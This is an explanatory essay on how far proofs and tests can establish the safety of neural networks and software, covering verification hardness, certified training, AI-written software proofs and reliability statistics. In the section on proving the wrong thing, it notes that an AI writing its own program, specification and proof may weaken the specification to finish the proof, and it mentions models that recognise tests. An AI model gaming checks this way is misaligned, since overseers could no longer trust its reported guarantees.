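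How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program described by Ladner and colleagues, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but its properties are harder to prove. It replaces units that never switch within the region with units that do. The scrambled press controller had the same problem, since its code was complicated even though its behaviour was simple.

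For networks whose units have smooth curves, such as the sigmoid function, it isn't known whether any procedure can always correctly decide if a network has a given property. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that this question is equivalent to one about the exponential function, which Alfred Tarski posed and which has been open since the 1950s. But their result concerns exact real numbers, and computers store numbers in a limited number of bits. If a small error is acceptable, the related reachability problem is NP-complete.

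### Training is at least as hard on paper

Training is also hard in the worst case, so none of this shows that verification is harder. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem of deciding whether a network of a given size has any weights that fit a given data set to within a target error. This problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, even with two inputs, two outputs, one hidden layer and a target error of zero. The class contains the problems that a fast method can translate into asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP and probably more. For some data sets of whole numbers, only irrational weights give an exact fit.

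A fast method for optimal training would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in NP. It would also yield one for verifying ReLU networks, because verification becomes an NP problem when "yes" and "no" are swapped. So in the worst case, optimal training is no easier than verification. Nobody knows whether a fast method for verification would also yield one for optimal training.

Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights, and nobody can verify networks of that size. One reason is that training doesn't have to be optimal. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights in small steps, isn't guaranteed in general to find the best ones, but a network that scores within one percent of the best possible is usually a success. A verifier that has checked 99% of the cases, however, still hasn't proved the property, because an input in the last 1% may violate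 it.

The other reason is that developers can choose the size of their network, whereas the hardness theorem fixes it in advance. If a network has more hidden units than there are data points, some set of weights fits the data exactly, unless the same input appears with different outputs. A developer who has trouble fitting the data can therefore use a bigger network. The verifier has to take the network it is given, and a bigger one usually has more cases to check.

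### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than that hard problems have no fast method. It says that any method for 3-SAT with n variables needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and the proof has a version in Lean.

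Some results about networks relied on the hypothesis, including Froese and colleagues' proof that deciding whether a layer of units ever gives the same output for two different inputs must take exponential time. That lower bound and any similar one for verification have now lost their support, although this doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier.

NP-hardness and coNP-hardness don't depend on the hypothesis. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would still prove that P = NP, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that P versus NP remains open. The refutation is also purely asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as n grows without limit. Cook quotes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali in which, for every fixed ε > 0, an algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in

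C<sub>ε</sub> (n + m + 1)<sup>c<sub>ε</sub></sup> 2<sup>εn</sup>

steps. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 variables, the last factor is only about 1,000. But C<sub>ε</sub> and c<sub>ε</sub> depend on ε, and the formula puts no limit on how large they are, so it doesn't tell anyone how long a particular network would take to verify.

### Training a network so that a proof exists

Training a network to fit data is easier than training it to behave well on every input in a region. The second goal requires reducing the worst loss anywhere in the region, where loss measures how wrong an output is. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, points out that computing this worst loss exactly is as hard as verification. Certified training replaces it with a bound that is quick to compute.

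Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A slight change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify it, and the property to prove is that no change up to a certain size does so. Interval-based certified training works as follows:

1. Take a training image with its correct label and let every pixel value vary by up to a fixed radius. This defines a box of images.
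2. Pass the box through the network with interval bounds, layer by layer, to get a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
3. Compute the loss as if the correct class got its lowest score and all the others got their highest.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce this loss, and repeat with other images.

Afterwards, a verifier tries to prove the property for each image in a separate test set.

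The loss in step 3 can never be too low. An attack, which searches the box for a single image that fools the network, gives a loss that can never be too high:

loss under attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss from interval bounds.

Networks trained on the left-hand side alone resist known attacks, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time. Training on the right-hand side alone makes networks easy to certify but worse at recognising ordinary images. The best recent methods of this type mix the two. The crude intervals that failed in the small example work better for training than tighter bounds do, partly because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

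*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the interval part of the mixture but replaces the attack part. A second network is first trained against attacks, and the main network then learns to match, on attacked images, the scores the second network gives the originals. Matching scores raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over De Palma's approach, which matches the second network's internal activity.

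### What the robustness figures measure

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with a mixed loss. The leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the timeouts to the proved cases, which gives the largest share of images on which the network could be robust.

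| Radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 8/255, the standard network correctly classifies 5,719 of 10,000 unaltered images. The verifier proved 3,549 of these robust, found that a small change fools the network on 2,036, and timed out on the other 134. The network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%, a narrow range because so few images timed out. Empirical robust accuracy, which is accuracy under the attacks that people have actually tried, can't fall below 35.49% whatever attacks are invented later, as long as they stay within the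 radius. A good enough attack would bring it down to 36.83% or less.

The gap is larger when researchers compare different networks. De Palma reports that networks trained against attacks have much better ordinary accuracy and empirical robustness than certified ones. But the gap between one network's accuracy under attack and another's certified accuracy doesn't measure how much more work verification takes than training. Some of it may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet, and some to robust images that the verifier can't prove robust. The rest is accuracy lost in making the certified network provable.

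At 8/255, the main problem is that lost accuracy. A classifier that gets 57% of ordinary images right would be of little use, although De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how quickly their output can change do better at this radius. At 2/255, proof is a bigger obstacle. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but might be the more robust of the two, and the verifier can't determine whether it is. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone account for more than 16 days of computing. Ladner and colleagues warn that such computing demands are becoming a major bottleneck for this research.

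### How large a network can be

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck finished close behind, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Writing a good verifier therefore takes much less work than it used to, although the problem it has to solve is still coNP-hard.

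Most of the networks were small. ACAS Xu has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants), and the CIFAR-100 image classifiers have up to 3.8 million. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Another group of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which makes them far easier to verify.

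Language models are transformers, and the networks in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. The benchmark's networks classify images, and their designers made them shallow and narrow, replaced one standard component with another, and allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255.

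Verifiers may contain bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from vibecheck. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

### Sound, general and tractable: choose two?

Agarwal proposes more broadly that no verifier of alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. A general verifier here is one that is complete and covers an unlimited range of inputs, and a tractable one runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Agarwal gives a separate argument for why each property fails if the other two hold.

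One of these arguments would be enough. If a sound and general verifier can't be tractable, then no verifier has all three properties. For ReLU networks, Agarwal's argument for this relies on the known hardness of verifying them, and it holds as long as P ≠ NP. For models with unlimited memory or precision, it uses Rice's theorem.

The second argument is much weaker. It assumes that two networks can give identical outputs on every input yet differ in alignment because their internals differ. But the full theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on a network's output for each input. These assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to any definition of alignment.

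Much of Agarwal's evidence for the first assumption is about models that agree on their training data and differ elsewhere. In one case, an agent trained on a game where a coin was always at the end of the level learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. An agent that follows the coin would behave differently in those levels, so a verifier that covers every input could distinguish the two agents. Internal differences that never affect the output might still matter, for example because further training could bring them out, but checking for them is different from verifying safe behaviour.

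The third argument is that a fast verifier can examine a model on only a limited number of inputs, and two models may agree on all of those and differ on others. This is true for black-box access, but a verifier with white-box access doesn't have to try inputs one at a time. In the small example, sloping-line bounds covered every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 in one calculation.

The hardness result still rules out a fast method that is right about every network. Agarwal suggests that limiting the inputs to a bounded region makes fast and sound verification possible again, but the example given also fixes the size of the network. If the size isn't fixed, the theorem of Froese and colleagues applies, because a bounded region can still have an interior. A better option is to give up completeness. Interval bounds are fast and sound but fail to certify many robust networks, and certified training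 produces networks that they can certify. This puts Christiano's reply to Wentworth into practice, with the loss of accuracy shown above.

### Nobody can write down "safe"

Everything so far applies only to properties that can be stated mathematically. Each competition problem specifies a region of inputs and inequalities on the outputs. This suits image classifiers fairly well, because "the score for 'dog' stays above the other nine scores" is a set of inequalities. A language model outputs scores for possible next pieces of text, and nobody knows how to express "gives no working recipe for a nerve agent" as inequalities on those scores. Agarwal contrasts alignment with aircraft controls and medical devices, for which engineers can measure error against a defined target, and argues that alignment has no agreed target.

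One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, is about recognising certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model. The box could also exclude new rephrasings and include sentences with a different meaning.

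A second network can also judge the output, with the two networks verified together. In another example from the competition, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the property is that the estimate stays close to the request. A proof would show that the two networks agree, but not that the vehicle appears at the right distance. Likewise, if a second model judged a language model's output, a proof that the judge rates every output as safe would not rule out unsafe text that fools the judge.

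Some properties of a language model's output are easy to state exactly, for example that an agent never issues a command outside an approved list. A short program can enforce this property by checking each command and blocking any that isn't on the list, much as the last step in the press controller does, so nobody needs a proof about the network. A proof would be most valuable for properties that no such filter can enforce, but for language models those are mostly properties that nobody can yet state precisely.

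## What has it cost to prove software correct, and what has AI changed?

Programmers have tried to prove properties of ordinary software for more than half a century. For most of that time, proving a program correct took several times as much work as writing it, so hardly anyone did it. In 2026, AI systems began writing such proofs in bulk, including for programs that weren't designed with proof in mind.

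The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), that testing can show that a program has bugs but is hopeless for showing that it has none, so real confidence requires a proof. He thought that proving a program correct after writing it only adds to the programmer's burden. He wanted programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand", working out what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it.

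*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter article, notes that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with few enough inputs to try them all.

For other programs, a proof needs an argument that holds for every input. Suppose a program copies a message into a space of 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and i counts the bytes copied so far. In each round, the program stops if i has reached 64 or the message has ended. Otherwise it copies the next byte into position i and adds 1 to i.

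The claim to prove is that i is between 0 and 64 at the start of every round. It holds at first because i is 0. If it holds at the start of a round that copies a byte, then i is at most 63, because the program stops at 64. The byte therefore lands inside the space, and i is at most 64 afterward. So the claim holds in every round, and the program never writes outside the space, however long the message is. If the programmer had forgotten to stop at 64, the second step would fail and expose the bug. The proof is short because it only has to state the programmer's reason for adding that check.

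### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The best-known proof about a large program concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

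Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts its proof at about 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and methods the team had to develop first. The proof therefore took five to nine times as much work as the kernel, depending on how much of the groundwork is counted. The team expected the proof of a second kernel of the same kind to take only about six person-years, which would still be nearly three times the work of building it.

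The proof showed that the C code always does what a separate, more abstract description of the kernel requires. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof revealed another 144.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

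Independent testing gives some idea of what that effort achieved. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who tested C compilers on random programs. They spent about six CPU-years looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code and found none in the version under development in 2011, though they found some in every other compiler they tested.

### Building for proof

Both projects followed Dijkstra's advice. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how seL4 was designed to make verification tractable. The programmers avoided several features of C that are convenient to use but hard to reason about, such as calling a function through a pointer. They could do this because they were writing the code themselves. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, also by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, goes further and describes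 a way to generate code and proof together, so that the programmer doesn't have to write a separate proof of everything.

Someone who wants to prove a property of existing code has no such control. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an attempt to do this for the library that nearly every program written in Rust relies on. Amazon engineers, academics and volunteers have produced thousands of proofs, but the Foundation says a fully verified library will take time.

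Until recently, software seemed to support the claim that checking something is harder than making it. Even under good conditions, proving a program correct took several times as much work as writing it, and proving old code correct usually took even more.

### AI systems learn to write proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes there do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker will reject any nonsense a model invents, and the model can then try again. The checker is a small program, so people have much less to trust than if they relied on the model's own judgment. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream.

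An early report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to act as project manager. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) then tested AI agents on 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust, and the best agent completed more than 80% of them. People had already verified these systems, so the tasks were easier than starting from scratch.

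By May 2026, researchers were applying the models to software in commercial use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe how they proved production cryptographic code correct. A set of tools translates the Rust code into Lean, an existing library supplies a mathematical description of what the code should compute, and two AI provers fill in the proofs that the code matches the description.

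### 239 proofs in a few weeks

The largest result came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, none of which they had designed to be verified.

The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of random or mutated inputs to see whether any make it crash. For example, a fuzz test for cJSON, a small library that reads JSON data, gives the library a string of bytes to read and prints the result if it succeeds. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, runs tests like this continuously on open-source projects, so the projects' developers had already written the short programs that connect each library to the tester. The researchers call these programs entry points.

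Claude had to prove that the compiled program would exit normally on every input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, rather than run the entry point on many inputs as the test does. It wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small part that checks each step, accepted them for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

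The theorems cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself make a program hard to verify. The theorems also state that each program stops. The halting problem didn't prevent anyone from proving this, because the theorems concern only 239 particular programs, written by people who meant them to stop.

Proof has an advantage over fuzzing when a bug sits behind an unlikely condition. Suppose a program crashes only if eight bytes of the input match a value that the program computes by scrambling the rest. A fuzzer that guesses those bytes at random, 100,000 times a second, would need almost six million years on average. Real fuzzers do much better than guessing because they track which parts of the program each input reaches, but good scrambling gives them little information about which bytes will match.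 A proof has to cover both the case where the bytes match and the case where they don't, and the rarity of a match doesn't make that case harder to cover. Anthropic reports that the work uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years, and Claude patched the bugs it found.

### Does proof still cost more than code?

Proofs are longer than ever. The 239 proofs total about 180 million lines, none of which a person has to write or read. That is roughly 750,000 lines for each entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. For the code to be as long as the proofs, the libraries would have to average almost 1.5 million lines each, but cJSON's main file has about 3,000.

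For at least some software, proving a property of the code now takes less human effort than writing it, where it once took more. Developers spent years writing many of these libraries, and a small team with AI proved the no-crash property in weeks. The team did this after the code was written, which Dijkstra had advised against because it put too much work on the programmer. That objection is much weaker now that the programmer no longer has to do that work.

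The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, because not crashing is a much weaker property than doing everything a full description requires. The set of 239 also leaves out the failures. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for other entry points that Claude couldn't prove, and that some of the proofs needed changes to the code first. AI has also made writing code much cheaper, so the ratio between the cost of proving code and the cost of writing it may have changed less than either cost has. If AI systems do both jobs, proving a program may well still take more computing than writing it.

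Still, the old figures no longer support a general claim that verification takes too much work to be practical. They mostly measured how long experts took to write proofs by hand, not the problem's computational complexity.

### What the proofs assume

The no-crash theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer, in which each program runs on its own as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a simplified Linux. If the model of Linux is wrong, a proved program could still crash on a real machine. Anthropic is releasing the components that users have to trust, so that others can look for such mistakes.

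Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V, and x86 instructions are much harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's post, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. This project also combined frontier models with human experts. Both projects work on compiled programs, so neither has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

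A small error in how a proof models the computer can matter a lot. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains, usually found by adding the two end positions and dividing by two. Programmers long regarded this method as proved correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library had contained a bug for about nine years. The proof was valid for mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but the integers in the Java code have a maximum value, and on a very long list the sum exceeds it and comes out negative.

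Andrews and Zhang (2026) guard against this sort of mistake in *Formalizing CPython*. They had AI agents copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. The copies use the same arithmetic as the original, which wraps around to zero when a number gets too large. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 this had produced 4,071 accepted functions, 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

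The theorems are certain to hold for the copies, but only testing and review support the claim that the copies match the real functions, and testing can miss bugs, as Dijkstra complained. This is still far better than relying on tests alone, because copying the source line by line leaves little room for mistakes.

### Proving the wrong thing

The other way a valid proof can mislead is if the specification, the statement being proved, falls short of what people wanted. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program proved to sort a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. If the specification adds that the output must be as long as the input, a list of zeros of that length satisfies it. The specification describes sorting only if it also requires the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the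 input, each the same number of times.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever the program does. This can happen by accident when the specification includes an assumption that no input can meet. For example, a theorem about all lists with fewer than zero entries is true of every program, and a proof checker will accept it. Vacuous specifications are a particular risk when the same AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, because weakening the specification is often the easiest way to complete the proof.

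Some checks take little work. A reviewer can ask for an example input that meets all the assumptions, or plant a bug in the program and try to prove the broken version correct. If that proof still works, the specification is too weak to exclude the bug. But these checks catch only the omissions that somebody thought to look for.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked a model to formalize one of the company's own programs and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the sorting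 example suggests that they are right.

Anthropic's no-crash proofs largely avoided this difficulty, because nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash and the fuzz tests already existed. But many serious bugs don't cause crashes. An online shop's software might, for example, let a customer claim the same refund twice while running smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs like this, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because there is no general sign, like a crash, that something has gone wrong. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

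That is encouraging because it suggests that a model can often guess a program's unwritten rules well enough to notice when the program breaks one. But finding bugs this way doesn't prove that no logic bugs remain, which would require a complete list of the rules. Andrews and Zhang say that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Without such a definition, a proof can show that the program does what its code specifies, or that two parts of it agree, but not that an odd result was unintended.

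### What carries over to AI models

The new methods apply directly to the ordinary software around an AI model. A developer could prove that the filter on an agent's commands allows only those on an approved list, or that the agent's sandbox blocks access to files outside it. The methods also apply to code that a model writes.

Advances in proving software correct carry over poorly to the model itself. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and an AI might well be able to prove that the program never crashes. That proof wouldn't show whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, which depends on the model's billions of weights rather than on the program that multiplies them.

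The software proofs were possible because programmers had reasons for the code they wrote. In the 64-byte example, the programmer had a reason for each step, so the proof was short. Even in messy old libraries, most of the code is there because somebody thought it would work, and a prover can try to reconstruct why. Nobody chose a model's weights for a reason that a proof could spell out, so network verifiers rely on bounds and case-splitting, which don't scale to models of that size.

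An AI might find the missing reasons by studying the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this by hand on very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The better they understood how a network worked, the shorter they could make a proof of its accuracy. But small errors with no pattern they could describe added up and weakened the guarantees, and this seems likely to get worse in larger networks. Gross and Agrawal also worked on the no-crash proofs.

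### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it.
- A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
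- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The press controller shows why the world model is necessary. Proving that the press never closes while sensor 1 is on doesn't prove that it never crushes a hand, because the sensor might fail. A world model would include that possibility. If the sensor misses a hand once in a million times, and workers put a hand under the plate 1,000 times a year, the chance that the press closes on a hand in a given year is at most one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees like this, which limit the probability of harm without reducing it to zero, and world models that allow for uncertainty.

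In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification can't deliver strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols model the world accurately. Engineers have good models of some machines, but nobody has a model of the human body that could establish which DNA sequences are harmless. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the present state of whatever it describes.

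The objection is strong for an AI with access to the whole internet and weaker for one that controls a power grid or a factory, where engineers already use models with known margins of error. In the press example, the one-in-a-million figure has to come from testing the sensor, and the guarantee is only as good as that test. But testing a simple component whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching is much easier than measuring the safety of a language model.

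Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines. AI proof-writing has also advanced faster than most people expected. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* covered a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which a model had to write both a program and a proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 27% of those in Lean. Less than a year later, Claude was proving properties of whole compiled programs.

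This progress has mostly helped with the verifier. The CPython project suggests that AI can also help build models, at least of a system that has available source code and that anyone can run tens of thousands of times to compare results. A chatbot's effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and there is no source code describing how people behave.

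## How much can a finite number of tests show?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model never does the things people worry about most, so developers test it instead. The number of tests limits what a clean result can show, even if each test is a conversation picked at random from real use, a perfect judge marks every answer, and the model behaves just as it would with a customer. (The next section covers models that break the last condition because they recognise tests.)

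### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations all go well is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−np</sup>.

The chance that all n tests are clean falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is about 3. So if the failure rate p were above 3/n, the chance of n clean tests would be less than 5%. After n clean tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

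If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, that supports a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, because it covers how often failures happen, not whether any exist. It also applies only to the mix of conversations that the tests came from. A model that fails once in a million ordinary conversations may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording.

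Showing that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes three million tests without a failure. At a billion conversations a day, a model with that failure rate would still fail 1,000 times daily. Keeping failures below one a day requires a rate under one in a billion, which takes three billion tests without a failure to show.

That is only three days of such a model's traffic, and a large developer could generate it by running many copies at once. Judging the results is harder. Reviewing just three million conversations at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An automated judge is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many tests. If it also wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, three million tests produce 3,000 false alarms.

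The rule also means that making a model safer can be easier than confirming that it is safer. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth may take one small change to the training data or a great deal of research, but confirming the improvement takes ten times as many tests either way.

### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate, a single system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that one system meets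 the requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Someone testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allowed, the average wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years.

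Some engineers hoped to do better by extrapolating from debugging. A program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, so engineers can fit a curve to the past rates to predict the next one. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

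Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that seldom have to act. The number of tests depends on how many inputs the system has to handle, and a flight controller handles ten or more a second. If a system had to act only once a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time, but some uses of AI might resemble it. If an AI makes one major decision a month, testers could first try it on millions of simulated decisions, provided they can make the simulations realistic.

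Computing is far cheaper than it was in 1993, so testers can run many more tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers can be fully trusted.

### What aviation does instead

The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods for estimating them weren't reliable enough. It gives guidelines on good development practice and documentation, so approval depends largely on how the software was made. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, regulators therefore require a very low failure probability but accept "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement.

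Other standards make more use of statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. In such cases, engineers who follow a standard without quantifying reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

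A good development process is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a method has succeeded on all n projects so far and we knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for a flight controller. The estimate also assumes that the next project is like the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. AI developers who change their training methods with each new model face the same difficulty.

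By 2011 they were still complaining that there was little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. They also thought the standards were wrong about what good practice shows. Practices that prevent and remove bugs are evidence that a program may have no faults, and so would never fail, however long it runs, but they are not direct evidence that a faulty program fails less often than, say, once in a million hours.

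Another option is to avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time said that engineers should never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which meant adding separate safety mechanisms. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous case in 10,000, and they fail independently, only one case in 100 million will get past both. Testers could check that each safeguard meets the one-in-10,000 standard with about 30,000 failure-free tests. But when researchers had different teams write programs for the same task, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Combining the programs helped much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

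### How much testing can a good process save?

Suppose a training method produces two kinds of model: faultless ones, which never fail, and faulty ones, which fail once in 100,000 conversations. Let c be the share of faultless models. All the faultless models pass n random tests, and so does a share e<sup>−n/100,000</sup> of the faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is faulty after n clean tests is

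(1 − c)e<sup>−n/100,000</sup> / [c + (1 − c)e<sup>−n/100,000</sup>].

A developer who wants this to be one in a thousand can use the formula to work out how many tests to run. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer's figure for c is wrong and only half of the models are faultless.

| Share the developer believes is faultless | Clean tests the developer runs | Real chance that a model that passes is faulty |
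|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 470,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 230,000 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 50% |

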